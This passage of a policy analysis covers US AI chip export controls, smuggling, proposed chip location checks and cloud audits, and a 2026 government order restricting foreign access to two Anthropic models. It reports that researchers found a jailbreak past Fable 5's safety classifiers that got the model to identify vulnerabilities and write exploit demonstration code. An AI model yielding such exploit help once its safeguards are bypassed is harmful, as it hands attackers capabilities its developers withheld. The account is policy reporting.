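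Smuggled chips can also sell for one and a half to two times the server maker's price, according to Epoch AI. One broker sold about 2,000 chips for $103 million when the maker's price was about $50 million, while another marked up an order of 4,800 by only 28%. H200 server prices tripled in mainland China, which also suggests that smugglers can't easily meet demand.

The evidence is mixed on whether smuggling can supply enough chips for a large cluster. One vendor told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order for 2,000. A developer that buys this way will struggle to assemble 100,000 matching chips in one place. But the Super Micro defendants allegedly moved tens of thousands of chips through one buyer. If most of those chips went to one or two developers, the export rules may have done little to those developers beyond raising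 their costs.

The controls have left China with considerably less compute than it would otherwise have bought, and have made some of that compute more expensive. They are much less reliable against a rich company that wants a particular number of chips and will pay a broker to get them. Officials who want to slow China's whole AI industry can reasonably count this as a partial success, but the controls give little assurance that a single military laboratory can't get a few thousand chips.

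The 2026 opening for H200 sales could reduce smuggling, since a company that can buy a chip lawfully has no reason to pay a broker double. Demand for smuggled chips seemed to fall when the United States lifted the H20 ban in July 2025, though Epoch AI could not tell whether demand recovered after Beijing restricted imports of the chip. Beijing has also held back H200 imports. If it continues to do so while the United States withholds Blackwell chips, brokers will still have many customers.

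## Checking where exported chips are and who uses them

BIS decides on chip exports mainly from documents that companies file before the chips leave. According to Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?*, BIS then looks for diversion using trade data, intelligence, industry tips, voluntary disclosures and occasional overseas checks. These sources have led to indictments, but BIS cannot use them to find where a particular chip is today. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told AI Frontiers that BIS had "no reliable way" to know where chips end up after the first export (*Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*).

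Researchers have proposed various ways to check. Each of them helps to answer one of three questions:

- Where is the chip?
- Who is the customer?
- What is the customer using it for?

Knowing where an exported chip is may not help establish who uses it, since a developer elsewhere can rent a chip that stays in an approved data centre.

### Ten methods and their ratings

Avellar and Grunewald rate ten methods that BIS, exporters or private auditors could introduce within about a year. They judge effectiveness against three kinds of opponent: well-funded organisations with links to a state, companies that buy through shell firms, and brokers that exist to resell chips. A "high" rating means all three would find the method hard to evade. "Medium" means a sophisticated opponent could evade it, and "low" means even a moderately funded one could do so alone.

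The maturity rating depends on whether anyone already uses the method, in export control or elsewhere. "Relatively established" methods resemble existing ones but need some changes. The last column shows how much access an inspector needs to a company's buildings, systems or secrets.

| Question | Method | Effectiveness | Maturity | Intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the chip? | Export document checks | Low | Relatively established | Not invasive |
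| | On-site inspections | High | Established | Invasive |
| | Video inspections with fixed cameras | Medium | Relatively established | Relatively invasive, for setup only |
| | Video tours directed by an auditor | Medium | Relatively established | Relatively invasive |
| | Random requests to send in a chip | High | Novel | Relatively invasive |
| | Signal delay | High | Novel | Not invasive |
| Who is the customer? | Stricter customer checks | Medium | Established | Not invasive |
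| | Audits of those checks | Medium | Relatively established | Not invasive |
| What is the chip used for? | Comparing declared use with the customer's business | Low | Relatively established | Not invasive |
| | Audits of cloud providers' records | Medium | Novel | Relatively invasive |

Avellar and Grunewald based the ratings on their own judgement and did not test any of the methods. Some ratings look generous. For example, they rate signal delay "high" but also describe ways a capable opponent could falsify the results.

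Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) were stricter, asking whether each way of locating a chip was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Tavenner reports that only on-site inspections and signal delay met all four criteria. CSET rejected mail-in inspections as too insecure, though they resemble the random requests that Avellar and Grunewald rate "high". BIS would pick a serial number at random and give the owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship the chip to a nearby American embassy or consulate. This would add little to normal repair work, since one study found that data centres replace about nine in every 2,000 such chips each year. But embassy staff would have to recognise a substitute chip with a false label.

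None of the methods for checking customers or uses rates "high". This has mattered more since the November 2026 rule on rented chips, because a data centre can break that rule while complying with every rule on chip location.

### Visiting the data centre

An on-site inspection, as Avellar and Grunewald describe it, has four stages:

1. **Documents.** Before the visit, the company sends its export licence, a statement of how it uses the chips, an inventory with serial numbers, a plan of the racks and its delivery records. It also names the staff who will guide the inspectors.
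2. **Counting.** The inspectors check the guides' identities, then compare the equipment with the inventory. They pick a random sample of chips, read the serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and make sure the machines work.
3. **Evidence.** They take photographs that record the time and place, and save copies of the matching inventory records.
4. **Report.** They list any discrepancies and the company's explanations, and recommend further action if necessary.

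Checking that chips work is important because prosecutors in the Super Micro case allege that the defendants used dummy servers to deceive inspectors. A stronger test is attestation, in which a powered-on chip proves its identity with a unique secret key.

Inspectors do not need to examine every chip to find a large diversion. If an operator has secretly sold a tenth of its chips, a random sample of 30 serial numbers has about a 96% chance of including at least one that is missing:

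1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.96

If 1% of exported chips are missing, inspectors need to check about 300 at random to have a 95% chance of discovering that at least one is gone. They also need an accurate list to sample from, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) generally receives inventories only from validated end users.

Inspectors can only visit sites they know about. Avellar and Grunewald point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose early inspections concentrated on particular facilities and missed Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in the 1980s. The agency later began using a much wider range of information about each country. This suggests that BIS should use intelligence and trade data, as well as the addresses companies give it, to choose where to check for chips.

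### What BIS can afford

Inspections take a lot of staff time, so Avellar and Grunewald would reserve them for risky exports and for cases where another check has turned up a problem. A two-person team that needed a week per site, including travel and the report, would take more than two years to visit all 117 of Malaysia's approved data-centre projects once. By then, many of the chips inspected on the first visits could have been moved.

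BIS was already short of staff. A Bloomberg article from April 2026, described in CSET's *Trump’s AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (2026), examined the shortage and delays in licensing. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that the bureau's limited resources have made cracking down on smuggling "almost impossible".

The administration requested $450 million for BIS in 2027, which is 18% of the value of the servers in the Super Micro indictment. The bureau must also use that money to license and police all the other goods it controls. Avellar and Grunewald want BIS to accredit private auditors, who could do most of the inspections and document reviews. BIS has no such system yet, and it would have to ensure that auditors did not depend on the companies they inspect for future work.

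Private companies can already do some of this checking. Nvidia visits customers to check that its products are still there, and its inspections at Megaspeed left about 50,000 imported chips unaccounted for. That discrepancy was a good reason for investigators to ask questions, but they could not tell from it where the chips were.

### Measuring distance by signal delay

A cheaper approach is to measure how long the chip takes to answer a signal. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip an unpredictable message, which the chip signs with its secret key and sends back. The signature identifies the chip, and because the message is unpredictable, nobody can prepare the answer in advance.

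The signal has to cover the distance twice, once in each direction. The total path therefore cannot be longer than the signal's speed multiplied by the round-trip time, and the chip can be at most half that far away:

distance ≤ (signal speed × round-trip time) ÷ 2

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km a second. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, or 0.01 seconds:

200,000 × 0.01 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

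The result is an upper limit on the chip's distance. The chip is probably closer, because cables rarely run straight, and network equipment and the chip itself add delay. These slow the reply and raise the limit, so they cannot make a distant chip look near.

Suppose the server is in Singapore. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km away, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds through fibre, and a chip that replies in 10 milliseconds can't be there. Even if the signal travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300,000 km a second, a chip with a 10-millisecond reply could be no more than 1,500 km away.

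A slow reply is much less informative. If the reply takes 40 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 4,000 km away, a range that includes Shenzhen, or it could be nearby on a congested network. An inspector can narrow the area by using servers in several cities, because the chip must lie within range of all of them.

CSET estimates that delay measurements can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That distance corresponds to about a third of a millisecond of delay. It is enough to tell Malaysia from mainland China, but not always Singapore from Johor Bahru, the Malaysian city just across the strait. Satellite positioning is far more precise, but *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early study from IAPS, where Grunewald works, argues that delay is harder to falsify and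 precise enough for export control.

The method has three other limits:

- **It cannot identify the user.** The time depends only on the path between the server and the chip. A chip in Johor replies just as quickly when its customer is in Beijing as when the customer is in Kuala Lumpur.
- **It works only when the chip is running and connected.** A chip in a crate or a warehouse cannot reply. Silence is a reason to investigate, but the chip may simply be broken or in storage. American authorities have secretly put tracking devices in some high-risk shipments, according to a Reuters report that Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) quotes.
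- **It depends on secure chips and servers.** Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, identify protection of the chip's secret key as the main security problem. A well-funded opponent might also interfere with the network or the servers.

Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost under $1 million to develop and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run. The upper figure is less than 3% of the budget request for BIS. But CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* calls the cost of location checks "feasible but non-trivial".

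CSET also simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare signal delay with on-site inspections. Signal delay found at least as many diverted chips per dollar in every scenario. The result depends on the simulation's assumptions, but one bad guess is unlikely to explain it across so many combinations. The two methods also complement each other, because BIS could use signal delay to decide which sites to visit. CSET recommends this, and wants a single organisation to be responsible for each chip's location even after the chip changes hands.

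### Auditing cloud customers

To find out who is using a chip and how much, an auditor has to look at the cloud company's records. Much of the information already exists, since providers need it to bill customers and detect fraud. Ansari lists the type of chips, the hours used, the way the chips connect to each other, and their power consumption and data traffic. From these, an auditor can work out how much computing a customer has done:

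total operations = peak speed × utilisation × seconds × number of chips

Utilisation is the share of the chip's peak speed that the customer achieves in practice. For 700 H100s that run for 30 days at 40% utilisation:

989 trillion × 0.4 × 2,592,000 × 700 ≈ 7.2 × 10²³ operations

These 700 chips have a combined TPP of about 11 million, just under the 12 million limit for Chinese companies in the November 2026 rule. But the customer could use them to carry out 10²⁵ operations in about 14 months. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than that has "high impact capabilities". An audit of total computing would detect this, but the American limit doesn't depend on how long a customer rents the chips.

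Avellar and Grunewald proposed these audits before the November rule, mainly to prepare for future limits on cloud computing. The audits are now useful for complying with that rule, because allocation records show how many chips each customer had at once, which a provider needs to know to keep a data centre under 12 million TPP. The provider must still find out who owns each customer. For this, they suggest commercial software that searches company filings for hidden links to restricted organisations, though its accuracy depends on the quality of its data.

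Records of this kind show how much computing a customer bought but not why. Software can sometimes recognise AI training from power use and data traffic. Ansari reports that it was right 95% of the time in one set of tests, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who try to disguise their work. Even at 95% accuracy, half of its alerts would be false alarms if one job in 20 were AI training and the software made mistakes equally often on both kinds of job.

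To learn more, an auditor has to see the customer's code, data or model, which may be the most valuable things the company owns. Scher and Thiergart discuss having a verifier repeat part of the customer's work in a data centre that both sides trust, but admit that this would be hard to create. According to Ansari, Egan and Heim propose that providers instead count each customer's chip-hours, without looking at the code or data, and issue warnings as the total approaches a legal limit.

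One provider's records also don't show what a customer rents from other providers. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that cloud companies should share warning signs with each other, as banks do to detect fraud. Providers may be reluctant to tell competitors about their largest customers, so reporting to BIS or an independent auditor would probably be easier.

Audits that cover only the largest customers will miss some dangerous work. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that a weapons project might not need an exceptional amount of computing. Lower audit thresholds would catch more of these projects but also bring many ordinary businesses under scrutiny.

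### Practice in late 2026

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The free software lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. It covers more than 100,000 chips so far, which is fewer than Megaspeed alone imported.

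The requirement would cover companies like Megaspeed. But Voltgrid News reports that Nvidia has not said when neoclouds must comply, which chips are covered or what happens to a company that refuses. Attestation works only on Blackwell chips and the newer Vera Rubin generation, which leaves out the H100s and H200s already abroad.

There is little public evidence from trials. Avellar and Grunewald cite a successful but rudimentary test of signal delay on H100s. The test shows that the basic idea works, but not how often a full system would raise false alarms or miss chips that someone was trying to hide. CSET recommends that BIS first let companies try different methods and choose one only after a testing period.

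Congress may require location checks. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes the Chip Security Act, which Republican Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas introduced in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed a House version in March 2026, which would give the Commerce Secretary up to a year to require security mechanisms on exported AI chips.

The committee's text of the bill counts both signal delay and "periodic on-site audits" as security mechanisms, and the Commerce Department would choose which to require. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that inspections on a predictable schedule give a company time to prepare. Rehman has no legal background, but the point is sound, and BIS could address this by requiring short-notice visits in its regulations.

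In November, lawmakers were considering the act and two other chip-security bills for the Senate's annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The defence bill almost always passes, so inclusion would greatly improve the act's chances. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that on 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for adding a group of chip measures.

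### Objections from manufacturers, governments and customers

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other American chipmakers, opposed the act in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the act, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation. Nvidia's decision to require its own location software weakens the claim that tracking may be infeasible, though it is still fair to call the requirements untested.

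Manufacturers and customers also have reason to worry about security flaws. Software that reports a chip's location gives attackers another target, and buyers may suspect that it reports more than it should. Avellar and Grunewald propose a narrow connection between the location software and the rest of the chip, which would limit the damage from a flaw. Nvidia has made Fleet Intelligence open source, so customers can inspect the code. Neither measure removes the risk, and outside experts should test the system before governments require it.

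For host governments, the main issue is sovereignty, because American officials would be checking equipment that a local company owns, sometimes inside its building. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that large-scale tracking would need a level of international cooperation that does not exist. Measuring signal delay is easier to accept than a visit because it can reveal a chip's general location without exposing the customer's work. CSET proposes that a third party certified by BIS run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. Host officials can also join inspections, as Singaporean officials did when BIS visited Megaspeed. Washington could share the location results with the host government too, which would give Malaysia some of the information it has asked for.

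Sellers fear delays and lost business. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an Illinois server company with a hub in Malaysia, said that honest customers who had already passed background checks now faced another layer of compliance, and worried about "vilifying an entire region". Some buyers might eventually choose chips from another country to avoid American monitoring, though they have few alternatives for now.

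Location checks could also help these customers. Rudometkin said the company would gladly adopt Nvidia's software if it helped get orders approved. BIS could encourage this by processing licences faster for buyers that prove where their chips are and let auditors see who rents them. A careful Malaysian operator could then earn some of the treatment that American companies there already get.

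## Licensing the model itself: the June 2026 order and its trusted partners

Chip rules and location checks do not affect someone who sends questions to an American model over the internet. The United States has tried two ways of controlling the models themselves. In January 2025 it put the weights of the most powerful models on its list of controlled technology. In June 2026 it ordered one developer, Anthropic, to get a licence before any foreigner could use two of its models.

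### The 2025 classification for weights

The AI Diffusion Rule added an entry called 4E091 to the US control list. It covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. A cluster of 100,000 H100s, running at 40% of peak speed, would take about a month to do that much computing:

- Speed: 989 trillion × 0.4 × 100,000 ≈ 4.0 × 10¹⁹ operations a second
- Time: 10²⁶ ÷ (4.0 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days

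Open-weight models and companies from the favoured countries were exempt. A developer could work out in advance whether the entry covered its model, and a foreign company could tell from where it was headquartered whether it was likely to need a licence.

The entry controlled copies of the weights but not use of the model over the internet. If a Polish company had wanted to run such a model on its own servers, the American developer would have needed a licence to send it the weights.

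BIS never enforced 4E091, the control on model weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats the entry as rescinded in May 2025, but that month BIS only announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, and it did not delete the entry until November 2026. The control was therefore still in the regulations in June 2026, but it would not have stopped anyone from using a model online, so officials turned to other powers.

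### One model with two sets of safeguards

In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model to a small group of companies and agencies through Project Glasswing. They used it to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Attackers could use the same skills. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, found that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish its 32-step simulated attack on a network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

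On 2 June the White House issued an executive order on early government access to such models. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes a classified review, led by national security agencies, to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The process does not require a licence. Developers may volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before release, and the government may choose "trusted partners" to share that access.

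A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 was for the general public. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small number of Glasswing partners for defensive work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5's main extra protection was a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests resembling hacking. Getting past them, known as jailbreaking, might give a user some of the abilities Anthropic had reserved for its partners.

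A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

### From 12 June to 1 July

- **Friday 12 June.** At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It now needed a licence to export either model to any destination, or to let any foreign person use one, even inside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not check nationalities in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone and kept its other models running. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complains that the letter gave no details of the security concern.
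- **14 June.** More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.
- **15 June.** Reuters obtained the letter. Lutnick had written that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models. Anthropic's technical staff went to the Commerce Department for talks.
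- **23 June.** Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic, sued the government.
- **26 June.** In a second letter, Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to certain "trusted partners" without a licence. Fable 5 stayed off. On the same day OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model to a short list of partners that the government had approved.
- **30 June.** The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models.
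- **1 July.** Fable 5 returned to users worldwide, 19 days after Anthropic had turned it off.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a jailbreak that made Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic says it tested other models on the same tasks and found that many less capable ones, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could identify the same vulnerabilities. It says every model it tested could write the demonstration code. If so, foreign users could already get the capabilities exposed by the jailbreak from a Chinese model.

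Anthropic had a commercial interest in calling the flaw minor. The administration says Amazon raised concerns and Anthropic failed to respond seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic then trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also stops harmless coding requests more often.

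Anthropic also agreed to give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, report serious jailbreaks quickly, and set aside computing power for government research. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the result a "fragile truce". Relations had been bad since early 2026, when Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons and the government put it on a national security blacklist. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) points out how odd it was that one department considered Anthropic too dangerous for the government's own use while another considered it too dangerous for foreigners.

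### Who the trusted partners were

Lutnick listed the partners in an annex to the second letter. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that there were more than 100 institutions, all American, including major companies and government agencies. Anthropic described them as organisations that "operate and defend critical infrastructure", according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

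| Group | 12 to 26 June | 26 to 30 June | From 1 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| American public | Neither model | Neither model | Fable 5 |
| Approved American institutions | Neither model | Mythos 5 | Both |
| Their foreign employees | Neither model | Mythos 5 | Both |
| Public in allied countries | Neither model | Neither model | Fable 5 |
| Allied governments and companies that wanted Mythos 5 | Neither model | Neither model | Fable 5, with talks about Mythos 5 |

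The government did not publish its criteria for choosing partners. Lutnick wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place, but he set no standard that a foreign hospital or bank could try to meet. By contrast, data-centre operators seeking validated-end-user status in 2024 knew what to put in their applications. Lutnick also kept the right to change the list of partners "at any time".

According to Semafor, American officials had been concerned that Anthropic gave Mythos to partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company. If so, being based in an allied country was not enough to be trusted, and officials also considered each organisation's business ties.

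The second letter also based access on a person's employer. A French engineer at an approved American company could use Mythos 5, but the French government's cyber specialists could not. Anthropic's foreign staff regained the right to work on Mythos 5 that day but not on Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards. Lutnick probably did not intend this. Semafor wrote that officials were building the oversight system "on the fly".

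The order named only the two new models, so some outsiders kept access to the older Mythos Preview. They included Cisco and the industrial-security company Dragos, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had an invitation to join Glasswing but learned after the order that it would no longer get access.

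The process that followed is no more open. In August the White House completed a framework under the June executive order, but it does not plan to publish it, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes the order and the letter as a "quiet relocation" of access decisions out of open politics. The old threshold of 10²⁶ operations was public, though it was a crude measure of danger.

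### Is a chatbot's answer an export?

Lutnick used an is-informed letter, by which BIS tells one named company that specified exports now need a licence. The first letter cited two legal powers:

- The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.
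- Section 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

For these powers to support the order, the government has to show that the model is a controlled item, that using it over a network counts as an export, and that the powers extend to foreigners everywhere.

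The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item. Mayer Brown points out that Lutnick did not identify that other item. The Diffusion Rule had covered weights, which fit this definition more easily because they are a file that one person can hand to another. Anthropic's other possible defence, the exclusion for widely disseminated software, seems weak because the company had given the public access to Fable 5 without publishing the program or its weights.

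The BIS advisory opinions that had kept chip rentals outside the export rules also kept remote use of software outside them. In 2016 BIS added that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release of it, because such access reveals nothing. A Fable 5 user sends a prompt and gets an answer, but never sees the model's weights, design or code.

The government's best reply is that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese companies do. The Harvard Law Review essay compares this to ordinary software. The rules on releases to foreigners in the United States exclude the machine-readable version of a program, even though engineers can sometimes, with great effort, reconstruct the source code from it. By the same reasoning, a model's answer should not count as a copy of the model just because distillation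 is possible. Distillation is a good reason for Congress to regulate access, but it fits poorly with the rules that existed in June 2026.

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested another argument, that a particular answer might be controlled technology if it explained how to make a controlled item. That would avoid the problem, because the user does receive the answer. But it would justify blocking only those answers, and Lutnick restricted the whole model.

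The section on military intelligence applies to particular countries, but Lutnick used it to restrict users worldwide. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, but calls the worldwide requirement "without precedent". A Russian agent can open an account from London with false papers, which officials could cite in defence of the requirement, but the agent could also open one from Chicago with a stolen American identity.

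The order's legal basis was strongest for the Anthropic employees who handle the weights directly, because showing them the weights probably counts as a release of technology. These employees were among the first people the government exempted.

Commerce had more straightforward options. Mayer Brown suggests publishing a control in a temporary category that BIS keeps for new technologies, with technical thresholds that would apply to every developer. Congress could also pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS the power to regulate remote access.

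### A lawsuit without a ruling

The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion filed its complaint in federal court in Washington, DC, and asked a judge to cancel the order. The company has employees in Canada and had built its platform on Fable 5. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026), Legion argued that it had a contractual right to use the model and that the government had exceeded its powers under the export-control law. It also argued that the model's answers were "informational materials", which a separate law on economic sanctions protects from government control.

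Legion dropped the case once access had returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. The suit therefore settled none of the legal questions. Commerce could send another developer the same kind of letter. That developer would have to comply within hours or risk the "prompt criminal and civil penalties" that Lutnick threatened in June, and few companies would take that risk to protect their foreign customers.

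### The G7 talks

Leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, met in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June, while both models were off. Several raised access to American models with Lutnick on the sidelines of the opening dinner. The leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would let other countries use the models to strengthen their cyber defences, and a source said the partners could be countries or companies, according to Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models*.

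If the partners were countries, a small Italian hospital would qualify without doing anything, but so would any Italian company with a Chinese owner, unless the scheme added a headquarters test. If the partners were companies, officials could exclude risky ones but would have to examine each applicant, and large firms with offices in Washington would probably get in first.

Two days later, at a lunch with the leaders, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind proposed a US-led coalition to set rules for AI. Canada supported the idea, but the lunch produced nothing binding (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*). President Emmanuel Macron of France predicted progress on access in the coming weeks. The leaders' joint statement asked officials to assess how frontier AI might affect financial stability, productivity and jobs (Stargardter, 2026, *At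 G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto still describes the partner programme as "reported".

The talks do not seem to have produced an agreed scheme since then, and allies have sought access case by case. Anthropic had planned to add 150 more organisations in over 15 countries to Glasswing, and resumed work on this with the administration once the controls ended, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). The European Commission wanted more talks with Anthropic about Mythos and was using OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime. Joining Pax Silica, the American supply-chain group, gave European members no right to a model, just as it had given Singapore no right to chips. The EU and several European governments joined in late June, while Washington was still blocking their access to Mythos 5.

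Britain's position has arguably got worse. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without letting the AI Security Institute test it first, although similar American organisations got access. It was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which cites the Financial Times. It is unclear whether Washington was involved in the decision. The British government did not criticise the company directly. Britain is in Five Eyes, AUKUS and the top tier of the old chip rule, but none of these gives it the right to see an American model.

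### Will allies build their own?

Macron argued at the summit that nobody would buy American AI if they feared someone could shut it off at any moment. Woodward and Rogoyski make a similar point with their comparison to Galileo, Europe's alternative to GPS.

European governments approved Galileo's development in March 2002, almost two years after the United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal, because Washington could still deny the signal in a crisis. Likewise, the allies still had reason to worry after Fable 5 returned on 1 July, because the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw it again.

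But Galileo did not offer its first services until December 2016. Europe could wait that long because a navigation system as good as GPS stays useful for decades. A European model that took ten years to match Fable 5 would be obsolete when it arrived. Allies would have to match the leading American companies and do so again every few months.

AI users can also switch to another supplier, an option GPS users lacked. A company can often change models by changing some of its software, and may already have an account with a second supplier. A shut-off is therefore more likely to move customers to an existing competitor than to make their governments build a new one, and many of those competitors are Chinese.

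Graylin and Rosenwasser argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (2026) that this is already happening. The day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and promoted it as free of borders. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model based on Alibaba's Qwen. The Japanese company Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra as "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2% of traffic on the routing service OpenRouter in late 2024 to about 61% of use among its top models in 2026.

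These examples show that competitors saw a chance to advertise, but they don't show that the order changed much. Z.ai could not have trained GLM-5.2 overnight, and most of the growth on OpenRouter probably came before June, when users had other reasons to choose cheap models. Europe's plans for AI gigafactories also predate the order. Better evidence would be a government or large company that cancelled an American contract because of what happened in June.

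Graylin and Rosenwasser also overstate the harm to American laboratories when they write that the ban locked out most of their own engineers. They base this on the share of technical staff born abroad, which is up to 70% at leading laboratories. But export law does not treat citizens or permanent residents as foreign persons, wherever they were born, so the share locked out must have been smaller.

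The dependence argument is most convincing when it concerns planning. A.J. Bhadelia of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, told Axios that governments had concluded they would work with American suppliers where they could and "build around what we can't". Cohere sells an alternative, so it benefits from this view, but the approach is sensible. Even a model weaker than Fable 5 would make a government safer if it could keep a hospital or a tax office running for a few weeks.

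### Did the danger justify the speed?

The government had a reasonable case for acting quickly. Anthropic itself says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and nearly all human experts. Fable 5 used the same underlying model, and on 12 June officials could not be sure that the jailbreak was as narrow as Anthropic said. If they wrongly waited, attackers could have used it to do irreversible damage to banks or power grids, whereas an unnecessary order would deprive customers of a product for a while. Commerce Department spokesman Benno Kass defended the order on similar grounds, stressing how quickly officials had resolved the problem.

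This supports a short pause for everyone, which Anthropic in practice imposed, but it is a weak argument for an order based on nationality. If the safeguards had failed, an American criminal could have used Fable 5 as easily as a foreign one, and Lutnick's letter would have let Anthropic keep serving the American if it could have told American users from foreign ones. The order also took Mythos 5 away from people who were using it to defend networks.

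Consumers in Paris had Fable 5 again after 19 days, but at that point Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over restoring Mythos 5 to its partners abroad, who had the most use for it.

Anthropic has proposed a way to make such decisions less arbitrary. With Amazon, Microsoft and Google, it is drafting a scale that would rate a jailbreak by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would score low on at least the first measure. A government could use the scale to set the threshold for a shutdown in advance, though it should not let developers do the scoring alone.

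### What allies can do about it

The cheapest way for allies to hedge against losing access to an American model is to keep a second supplier and an older model ready. Anthropic's other models stayed available in June, and Cisco and Dragos still had access to Mythos Preview. A second American supplier gives only partial protection, because the government was also limiting the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 that month.

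**Guarantees** would also cost little. Allies could ask Washington for published criteria, a notice period and a right of appeal. When BIS restricted rented chips in November, it gave existing data centres 90 days to get a licence, so notice is possible. A contract with the developer would not be enough, as Legion discovered. Even a promise from the US government would probably have an exception for emergencies, which officials would have invoked in June. A guarantee could still protect allies from shutdowns over trade or other unrelated disputes, which may be the more common danger.

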